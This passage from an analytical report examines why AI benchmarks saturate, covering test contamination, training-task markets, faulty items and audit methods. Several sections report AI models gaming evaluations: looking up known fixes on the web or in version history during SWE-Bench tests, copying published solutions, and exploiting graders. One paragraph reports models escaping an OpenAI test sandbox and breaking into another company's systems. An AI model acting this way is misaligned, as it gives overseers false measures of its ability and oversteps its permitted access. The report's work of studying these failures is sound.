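Leaks into the final stages of training are therefore a bigger concern. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-7B additional training on three different sets of examples. With 15,000 clean examples, it averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. With a slightly smaller set that included three copies of every benchmark question, it averaged 53.3%. With 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.2%. Compared with the first set, the leak added almost 11 points and the larger clean set added almost 19, so a big gain alone doesn't show that questions leaked.

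The effect of leaked questions also depends on the length of the answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems that require written solutions. Ten copies barely raised scores, while about 100 brought them close to the maximum. Models recalled long solutions less reliably than short ones, probably because a single wrong word can cause errors in the rest of the solution.

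When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains vanished. This seems to contradict Opoku and Banahene, whose models kept most of their gains on reworded questions. The results probably differ because the models in the MATH experiment had almost no mathematical ability and could only recite memorised answers. A more capable model can recognise a familiar problem in different words. Today's leading models are much more capable than those in either study, so rewording leaked questions probably does little to keep them from raising scores.

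Paraphrased test questions in the training data can raise scores too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for examples that posed the same task as a test question or gave away the key idea. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Easier contest problems were more likely to have a match, which limits how much the matches inflate scores, because models can often solve those problems anyway.

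Spiesberger and colleagues then trained three models on paraphrases of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They used four paraphrases of each question per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. These models scored 13 to 17 points higher than models trained only on clean data on the paraphrased half, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, which they had not seen in any form.

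These figures may overstate the effect on MuSR. The estimated rate came from MBPP, whose simple exercises resemble a lot of ordinary code, and the search found no paraphrases of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference also came from the clean model getting worse during training.

### Looking up the answer during the test

The clearest measurements of score inflation come from cases where a model looks up the answer during the test, because an evaluator can block the source and run the same model again. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by the coding company Cursor in June 2026, reports such an experiment. An AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks and concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of the successful attempts.

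Opus 4.8 found the fix or the corrected file on the web in 57% of all attempts. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which Cursor's copy of the test still included. Jain then removed the history and blocked all internet access except for downloads of standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, which suggests that the restrictions had little effect on a model that wasn't looking up answers.

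These figures show why the number of retrieved answers is a poor measure of score inflation. If Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the tasks and retrieved the fix in 63% of those cases, it retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks. Yet its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't look anything up, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix by itself. Some of the tasks it no longer solved may have faulty tests that a model can pass only by copying the real fix.

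Look-ups can still account for much of the apparent progress between two models. Jain also tested SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages. With open access, Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% and Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%, a gain of almost 15 points. Blocking the sources lowered the scores to 82.0% and 76.1%, which reduced the gain to about 6 points. About three fifths of the improvement therefore came from looking up answers. This share won't apply everywhere, since OpenAI's models generally lost less when sources were blocked, and the amount of searching depended on the prompt.

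Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes the same two shortcuts in another company's tests. Poolside removed the later project history and sent corrections to the benchmark's makers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch AI's tests block network access and delete all history after the original bug report.

In July 2026, models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their sealed environment and broke into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key, and that the independent investigation found it was aimed at the scoring system. The case is also hard to audit because the test records had been altered.

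### How well the defences work

Some authors add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to every file in a benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that authors protect benchmark files with passwords. Encryption also keeps web crawlers from reading the questions.

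These measures help only against direct copies, and only while everyone cooperates. A forum post about a question won't usually include the canary string, and anyone who has the password can publish an unprotected copy. Neither measure covers the original bug fixes behind SWE-bench, because they were public from the start. One agent in Jain's study found a web page that reproduced SWE-bench tasks with their hidden tests and fixes.

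Developers also filter out training text that closely matches known test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the published filters to the paraphrases they found, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Even exact copies can get through the filters. Olmo 3's training data included at least 49.5% of the logic benchmark ZebraLogic, an error its developers have since fixed.

Replacing the questions regularly gives better protection against leaks, because a model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet, though it may have trained on the material they are based on. Replacing them doesn't stop models from getting better at the task, and the top models on LiveBench still ended up with similar scores even though its questions were regularly replaced.

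Rewriting the old questions is a weaker substitute for writing new ones. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested rewriting methods on models that had been contaminated on purpose. Opoku and Banahene report that it covered 20 methods, and that no method that kept a question's meaning resisted contamination significantly better than the original test across all the benchmarks.

Developers could also measure contamination and correct for it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose deliberately adding a few test questions to the training data. The developer can then see how the model behaves on questions it has seen, and use this to calibrate detectors that estimate which others it has memorised. As few as ten planted questions were enough for the simpler detectors, though these often missed questions that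 had appeared only once in the training data.

The simplest correction is to give less weight to questions that the model has probably memorised. In simulations with 30% of the questions leaked, this worked well if the leaks were random. If the hardest questions had leaked, giving them less weight made the test easier, so the score was still too high. In that case, the developer has to estimate how the model would have done on the leaked questions without having seen them, which takes much more data.

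## Why do benchmarks with secret questions saturate too?

Akhtar and colleagues found that, among their 60 benchmarks, those with private test sets were no less saturated than the public ones. Secrecy also had no reliable effect in the regression that combined all the properties. If leaks were the main reason for rising scores, private benchmarks should take longer to saturate.

However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Twenty-nine of the 60 had high or very high saturation, so four picked at random would have about a 6% chance of including none of those 29. Even if none of the private benchmarks had been that saturated, the result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

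With only four private benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a large benefit from secrecy. Suppose secrecy halves the chance that a benchmark is saturated, from 48% to 24%. Two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the private group would then look no better than the public one. The study's abstract says that public test data do not affect resilience to saturation, but the evidence shows only that the researchers detected no effect.

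FrontierMath shows that keeping questions secret isn't enough to prevent saturation. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of the benchmark's problems unpublished, yet Tier 4 saturated in 14 months.

### How secret is a private benchmark?

A private benchmark's questions are hidden from the public, but not always from the developers of the models it tests. When an evaluator tests a commercial model over the internet, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and the developer may keep a record of them. The record doesn't include the answers, but the developer's staff could work them out.

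FrontierMath had a more serious problem, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to a large share of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25%, and then acknowledged the access. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and solutions, and that it was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check the results.

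There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, by checking which training methods raise the score or which branches of mathematics its models need more training in. FrontierMath was therefore only partly private for OpenAI, though it was private for most developers.

OpenAI's scores also differed from Epoch AI's. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini with a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. This difference isn't good evidence of a leak, because OpenAI had let the model reason for much longer. Epoch AI's lead mathematician read the records of the higher-scoring run and found that the model often caught and corrected its own mistakes.

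A better check would be to compare scores on the problems OpenAI has seen with scores on those it hasn't, if the two sets are equally hard. But this would detect only large effects, because with 250 seen problems and 50 unseen ones, a model that solves about half of each could show a gap of up to 15 points by chance.

### Three explanations

If a model does well on questions that its developer has never seen, there are three likely reasons. Its general ability may have grown, its developer may have tuned it to the benchmark's format, or its developer may have trained it on many similar tasks. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results when the test changes:

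| Change to the test | General ability grew | Tuned to the format | Trained on similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds |
| Same questions in another format | Score holds | Score falls | Score mostly holds |
| Different tasks that need the same skill | Score holds | Score falls | Score falls at least partly |

A secret benchmark makes only the first change, so a high score on it can't show which explanation is right. To find out, we also need a different kind of test. Suppose an old model scores 30% on both tests, and a new model scores 80% on the secret benchmark but 60% on the other test. If scores on the two tests normally rise at the same rate, about 20 of the 50 points gained on the secret benchmark are specific to it.

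General ability has probably grown a lot. Ho and colleagues could place models on a single ability scale because scores on many benchmarks rise together. They also estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability falls about sixfold each year. But scores would also rise together if developers practised for all the popular benchmarks at once, so the scale can't separate general ability from broad preparation.

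### Tuning to a known benchmark

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the word "benchmaxxing" for optimising a model for a benchmark without training on its questions. A developer might practise the answer format, guess what the grader rewards or generate similar examples. A high score that drops on altered or newly written versions of the test is the sign of benchmaxxing.

The drops on altered DeepSWE tasks, described in the previous section, fit this pattern. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects involved. Leaked solutions are therefore a less likely reason for the high original scores, but the scores may have dropped simply because the altered tasks are harder.

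Developers can also tune a model by choosing between versions of it. *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, by Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks, explains that a developer may have hundreds of internal versions for every model it releases. Researchers test these versions frequently and keep the changes that raise the scores.

This can produce gains that are only luck. If 100 versions are equally good, and chance moves their scores by about 2 points, the highest-scoring one will be about 5 points above its true level. Mechanize's staff say that developers often run each task dozens of times, which reduces the effect of luck. Secrecy prevents these lucky gains if the developer can't run the benchmark internally. But researchers can still choose methods that truly improve performance on that kind of question by testing them on a similar benchmark of their own.

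### How similar tasks train a model

One explanation is that developers can train models on similar questions. If an expert can write a question with a checkable answer in a few hours, a contractor can write another like it. A developer can buy thousands of these questions and use them for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the approaches that succeeded.

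Mechanize's staff point out that test items and training tasks have the same three parts: instructions, an environment to work in and a grader. For a software task, the environment might be a copy of a program with a bug, and the grader might run tests on the repaired code. A mathematics question may need no environment.

One common form of the training works like this:

1. The developer gives the model a task, and the model attempts it many times. The attempts differ partly by chance.
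2. The grader scores each attempt, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the average score of the group from each attempt's score.
4. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the choices made in above-average attempts become more likely, and those made in below-average attempts become less likely.
5. The developer repeats this with other tasks.

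Suppose the model makes 64 attempts and four succeed. The average score is 0.0625, so each success counts as +0.9375 and each failure as −0.0625. The model then shifts towards what it did in the four successful attempts. If all 64 attempts had failed, or all had succeeded, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing.

The average squared size of these adjusted scores is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This expression also appears in the earlier formula for how much a question reveals about a model's ability, so questions that measure a model well are also good for training it.

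For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and companies that make training tasks. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time. With a 2% success rate, there is a 73% chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. That chance falls to 6% when the success rate is 0.1%, and most of the computing power is wasted.

Developers also want tasks of varied difficulty. One person suggested mixing tasks that the model never solves with others that it solves 5% or 30% of the time. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it becomes able to solve some of the ones it never solved before. The developer may replace a task with a harder one once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A new benchmark on which every model scores close to zero may therefore be only slightly harder than the tasks that developers already use.

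### The market for training tasks

Most people who discussed prices with Barber and Denain put them between $200 and $2,000 per task. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. At the $95 an hour that GPQA's writers earned on average, $200 to $2,000 would pay for about two to 21 hours of work. The real number of hours is probably lower, since the price also covers checking, management and profit.

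The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam averaged $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions, which is at the bottom of this range. Developers can therefore buy training tasks that take as much work to write as many benchmark questions do, and they can buy more of them. One researcher had seen contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, which at the prices above would buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks, about as many as a typical benchmark contains.

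The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, half of $1 billion would buy 250,000 tasks, 100 times the number of public questions in Humanity's Last Exam. This is only an illustration, because the article covers plans rather than purchases and doesn't say how many tasks the money would buy.

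Some of the money pays for the environments. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a complex program such as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. One environment may support hundreds of tasks, so the cost per task can still be modest.

Computing power can cost as much as the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* says that a model writes about 100,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, per attempt on advanced training tasks, which costs $1.50 at the price of xAI's Grok 4. Using a task five times, with 64 attempts each time, therefore costs $480. Mechanize expected spending to rise about fivefold within a year, which would bring the total to $2,400. Mechanize, which profits when developers pay more for tasks, argues that they should pay more for good ones rather than waste computing power on bad ones.

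The suppliers include specialised start-ups and older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. Developers also make many tasks themselves, but according to SemiAnalysis, they outsource much of the copying of websites because it is slow. SemiAnalysis also reports that Scale AI, which helped to run Humanity's Last Exam, had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024 and was one of the developers' largest data contractors.

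The same suppliers may make both benchmarks and training tasks. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Suppliers often sell the same tasks to several developers, since exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. If competing models are trained on the same tasks, they may develop the same strengths, and their benchmark scores could bunch together sooner.

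There is some direct evidence that training tasks resemble benchmarks. The company Prime Intellect has offered to pay for training environments based on well-known benchmarks. Mechanize's chief technology officer, Ege Erdil, says that most early training tasks for software engineering gave models very specific requirements, and that their makers could often take both the code and the tests from public projects. SWE-bench Verified also took its code and tests from public projects, so anyone who knew this method could make similar tasks without seeing any of the benchmark's questions.

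But buying thousands of good tasks is harder than you would expect from the price. Models often find ways to get a high score without doing the work, and task makers may have to revise a grader many times to prevent this. Several people told Barber and Denain that the main limit was keeping up quality while making more tasks. A poor task can teach the model to exploit the grader instead of improving the skill that the benchmark tests.

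### How far practice carries over

Practice can raise scores on a secret benchmark only if what a model learns from one set of questions helps with others. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with GPT-2 Large, an early language model. Training on other material from the same domain as the test often helped as much as training on the test data. If that holds for current models, hiding the questions prevents training on the test data but still lets models gain about as much from related material. The size of the effect may be different, though, because GPT-2 Large is far weaker than today's models.

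In the MuSR experiment described in the previous section, Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models, which improved even on questions they had not seen in any form. A developer who bought questions similar to MuSR's might get some of the same benefit without any leak.

The best evidence on how practice affects comparisons between models comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025). They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test during training, which they don't regard as cheating. Newer models scored higher on MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, than older models trained with the same computing power. This could mean that developers had found better ways to train models in general, or that the newer models had practised more for this kind of test.

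To separate these possibilities, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing them. If the newer models had been better in general, they should have stayed ahead. Instead, old and new models then followed the same relationship between computing power and accuracy, so the newer models' advantage at a given level of computing power had come from training on such tasks.

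Practice doesn't explain all progress on MMLU, because models trained with more computing power still did better. MMLU is also public. But the additional training worked by preparing models for the type of task, and a developer could do the same for a benchmark with secret questions if its format is known.

Practice may carry over less to tasks that need a different kind of work. FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check, such as a whole number. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32% on it, but in informal tests the public version did poorly on school competition problems that required proofs. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had given the model more time and a programming tool for its test. Still, the results fit the view of one founder, who told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than other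 tasks do.

Coding ability can also vary between related tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested leading models on writing code from a description, completing unfinished code and repairing faulty code. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two of the three tasks but not on the third. Uneven results like these could come from different training, chance or other differences between the models.

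The link between the market for training tasks and the saturation of secret benchmarks is an inference. The market exists, the training method works and practice can help with unseen questions, but developers rarely disclose which tasks they buy or how much each set raises their scores. A developer could test the link by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power and giving only one of them tasks similar to a secret benchmark. If that copy did better than the other on the benchmark but not on different tests of the same skill, the gain would have come from practice.

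## How do faulty items distort the final stretch?

Benchmark scores can stop rising well below 100% while models are still improving, often because some items are faulty. The answer key may be wrong, the question may have several reasonable answers, or the grading program may reject correct work. A better model gains nothing on such items, and it may lose points that a weaker model got by making the same mistake as the item's author.

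### How faults get in

Checking a hard question properly takes about as long as solving it, and most benchmark organisers can't pay for that. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so the answers to the hardest questions often relied on the question writer's work alone.

HLE's filter made this worse. It kept questions on which the models' answers differed from the key, so it tended to keep questions whose key was wrong. If 5% of the roughly 70,000 attempts had a wrong key that no model matched, 3,500 faulty questions would have got through, or 27% of the 13,000 that passed. The 5% is only an illustration, and reviewers later removed many questions, but a filter like this can turn a small error rate into a large one.

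Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified have a different problem, because their tests come from the original bug fix. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that programmers mostly write such tests to confirm that one fix works rather than to accept every working fix.

OpenAI gives two examples from SWE-bench Verified. One task is to make a diagram tool show the types of a program's variables. The hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Another task describes one bug in a function for modular arithmetic, but the tests check for three because the original programmer fixed three at once.

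### Why the last unsolved items are often faulty

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty and impossible to pass. As a model improves, it fails fewer of the sound items but still fails all the faulty ones:

| Share of sound items solved | Sound items failed | Faulty items failed | Faulty share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
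| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 84% |

Aggarwal and Hu found this pattern in SWE-bench Verified. They had two AI judges look for tests that were too strict, and compared the results with the 30 best public submissions. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them had solved.

The pattern is weaker on benchmarks where models are still far from a perfect score. The pool of 23,250 image-and-text items that Yuan and colleagues studied included 695 that all 12 models got wrong. Human checkers found defects in 27.8% of those (about 193), so most of them may simply have been hard.

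Checking only the items that every model fails would also miss most of the faulty ones. After setting aside the easiest items and those that models could answer without the image, Yuan and colleagues removed 1,569 faulty items. At least one model had answered "correctly" on at least 1,376 of these.

### The noise ceiling of SWE-bench Verified

To screen out faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates, and kept 500. But in the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or faults in the tasks explained the small gain.

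OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be flawed. In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description, and the remaining seven had various other faults.

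These numbers give a rough noise ceiling, the highest score a model can reach by ability alone. Let q be the share of faulty items and g the chance that a very capable model passes one anyway. Then

ceiling = (1 − q) + q × g

With 82 faulty tasks out of 500, q is 16.4%. If a model can't pass any of them, g is 0 and the ceiling is 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, was 2.7 points below that. Under that assumption, the model with this score solved about 97% of the sound tasks, so there was little left to measure.

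The ceiling isn't a hard limit, because some of the flawed tasks may be solvable. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and they may include the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, apparently with help from contamination. If all 31 were flawed, g would be 38% and the ceiling would rise to about 90%.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, not to all 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Some of them may be flawed too, but o3 solved them consistently, so their flaws evidently don't stop a model from passing.

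Aggarwal and Hu's judges examined all 500 tasks and flagged 117. If all of those were impossible, the highest possible score would be 76.6%, which models had already passed. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Models can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, especially when it follows the project's usual conventions.

To check whether the flagged tests had rejected correct solutions, Aggarwal and Hu asked an AI model to loosen them and regraded 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% then passed. Counting all of these as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's total. However, when the model was asked to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks also passed. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong solutions that passed only because the tests were easier.

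Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests that rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing solutions from the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified. That is about 73 per system, somewhat more than the 33 to 60 that looser tests would add. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total score, but they leave many individual tasks with the wrong grade.

The stronger tests also had faults. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that on 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the new tests depended on how the original fix behaved. The researchers corrected or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections, but some of the remaining tests may also reject good solutions.

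### How models passed broken tasks on SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor, in a similar way. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

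If models couldn't pass any broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second. But the best model had scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second.

Weak tests explain part of this. The AI-assisted review flagged 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks for weak tests, and the engineers flagged 9.4%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes one such task, where a model has to add a cache to store results for later use. The tests check only the error handling, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes. If we treat the weakly tested tasks as passable, the ceiling rises to 76.7% using the AI-assisted review's count and 75.3% using the engineers' count.

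That still leaves about 26 to 37 tasks to explain. A model may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered the original code or looked it up. Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI report that one leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are almost 16% of the benchmark, which would be more than enough to account for the unexplained tasks. But Dan and colleagues don't name the model, so it may not be the one that scored 80.3%.

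Dan and colleagues then repaired the benchmark. AI-assisted audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, or about two hours per task. Whenever an engineer changed a task's instructions, another engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve it from the new text. By the end, the team had repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark.

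This doesn't mean that two thirds of the grades had been wrong. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the team changed only the grading files. For example, they stopped the grader from running every test in a large project, which had sometimes used up the computer's memory. Such a fault affects only some attempts. A more serious fault affected 141 tasks, whose tests required something the instructions didn't state.

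On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because the models are newer and many instructions now include details that solvers previously had to guess. Still, they suggest that few of the remaining failures on the old version came from tasks that were too hard, and that the faults made a nearly saturated benchmark look about 20 points short of a perfect score.

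### Wrong answers on expert questions

Questions written by specialists contain many errors too. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. The audit found that the published literature contradicted about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry answers or showed them to be misleading.

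HLE's organisers reported lower figures. In their checks, experts disagreed with the answer to 15.4% of questions overall and to about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer per question, the figure for those three subjects was 25%. Reviewers make mistakes too, so an audit that relies on one reviewer per question can make a benchmark look worse than it is.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the written solution, and AI models tried each question eight times as an additional check. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections to the repairable questions, and a final reviewer chose or combined these corrections to produce 1,143 revised questions. The team could not settle the remaining 689.

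One of the revised questions concerns a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asks how often the second model accepts a word if the two models are identical. The original answer was below 100%, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is what the theory predicts. An engineer might defend the original answer, so the question was arguably vague rather than wrong.

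Some revisions changed only the written solution, which the grader ignores, so the number of revised questions overstates the effect on scores. A better estimate comes from the change in scores. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points across all text-only questions and 38.04 points on those with a corrected question or answer. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the corrected ones make up about 26% (9.95 / 38.04) of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models.

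The highest possible score on the uncorrected version of HLE would be about 74% if models could never match the old answers to those questions. The models scored between 8% and 20% on them before the corrections, so the limit is probably a little higher. The best score without tools, 55.5%, is still well below that limit, but scores could stall long before 90%.

The corrections may favour AI models. Models suggested some of the repairs, and most of the people involved work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. If several models share a mistake, a reviewer might accept it as the right answer. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk, but some of the gain could still come from this bias.

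FrontierMath shows that careful experts make errors as well. Mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI said it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. It concluded that another 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time.

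In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI then had people check the benchmark and released a new version in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Even in Tier 4, the hardest set, 19 of 50 problems needed correcting or removing.

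Some corrections may not have changed the right answer. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, those could account for all of the 30% that Epoch AI had attributed to a mixture of errors and difficulty. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether models fail a problem because its listed answer is wrong or because it is too hard.

### Finding faulty items

Odd patterns in models' results can help reveal faulty items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model's average score summarizes its ability well, so models that do better overall should also do better on each item.

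Suppose six models score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark. If only the best three solve an item, the correlation between success on that item and the total score is +0.88. If only the worst three solve it, the correlation is −0.88. In the second case, the strong models may have found the right answer while the weak ones made the same mistake as the item's author, so an expert should check the item.

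Truong and colleagues combined this measure with two others that compare each item with the rest of the benchmark. They tried the method on nine benchmarks, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those items were faulty. No single measure found all the faults.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a related method. Of the items it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the others.

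These methods need some models to pass an item and others to fail it. If every model fails, the correlation is undefined. The methods are therefore least useful for items that no model has solved, and the other evidence suggests that these are the items most likely to be faulty on a nearly saturated benchmark. A sound item can also have a negative correlation if it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't.

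AI judges can examine an item that no model has solved. Aggarwal and Hu gave two AI judges only the task description and the tests, asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass, and flagged a task only if both judges thought some would fail. On tasks where earlier human reviews or agents' results had established whether the tests were too strict, the judges caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. The fair examples were clear cases, so the error rate on borderline tasks is probably higher.

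*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that this kind of audit, using five models, costs less than $15 for 50 complex tasks. The makers of a set of scientific programming tasks later confirmed 12 faults that the audit found, though its findings still need expert review. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran an AI auditor on 168 benchmarks and found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks.

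The grading program needs checking as well. Stanford AI Lab describes a review of the first 100 questions in one version of GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. About 30 were faulty, roughly 28 of them because of the grading. A grading program might accept "4" but reject "$4.00". Such faults can badly distort a ranking when models solve nearly everything else. After other researchers corrected GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last place to second.

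### Time for checking

Spending more time on each question doesn't automatically make it more reliable, because a longer solution has more places to go wrong. If an author has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, a ten-step solution has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a 50-step solution has about a 39% chance. A check that catches 70% of errors would reduce the 39% to about 12%, and a second, equally good independent check would reduce it to less than 4%.

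The checks are independent only if the reviewer doesn't start from the author's solution, because a plausible argument can lead the reviewer into the author's mistake. Solving the question from its text alone, as Dan and colleagues required for their revised instructions, tests the wording, the answer and the grading together. It also roughly doubles the cost of each question, so a fixed budget would cover only about half as many.

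AI can do some of this work, but perhaps not when it would help most. A model can spot an unstated requirement or a calculation slip without solving the whole problem. But to confirm the answer to a very hard question, it usually has to solve it. By the time models can do that reliably, the question is close to losing its value as a test.

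## Do benchmarks that took longer to write last longer?

If benchmarks saturate because people write each question in a few hours, those that took more work per question should last longer. GPQA, FrontierMath and METR's time-horizon tasks all took a lot of work per question by the standards of their time, so we can use their histories to roughly test this explanation.

### GPQA's price and lifetime

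GPQA cost roughly $100,000 to make, or about $223 for each of the 448 questions in its main set. At the contributors' average pay of $95 an hour, that would buy a little over two hours of work per question.

The real cost was probably higher. The three outsiders who tried each question spent more than an hour and a half on it in total, which would leave less than an hour for the writer and the two specialists who checked it. Either way, much of the money went on checking, so GPQA is better evidence of how total effort affects a benchmark's lifespan than of how writing time does.

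Over the two years for which Greg Burnham considered GPQA useful, on Epoch AI's podcast, the $100,000 works out at about $4,200 a month.

### How mathematicians wrote FrontierMath

Epoch AI asked more than 60 mathematicians to write original problems for FrontierMath, and other mathematicians reviewed the problems. It released the benchmark in November 2024 and added the harder Tier 4 in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

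vEnhance (2024), in *FrontierMath*, a blog post by a coordinator at the International Mathematical Olympiad, compares these problems with competition problems. A good competition problem needs a new idea, little calculation and no specialised knowledge. FrontierMath kept the first requirement and reversed the other two, because a model can run programs and has read a great deal of mathematics. A problem could therefore require a long computation with a single number as its answer, which a program can check.

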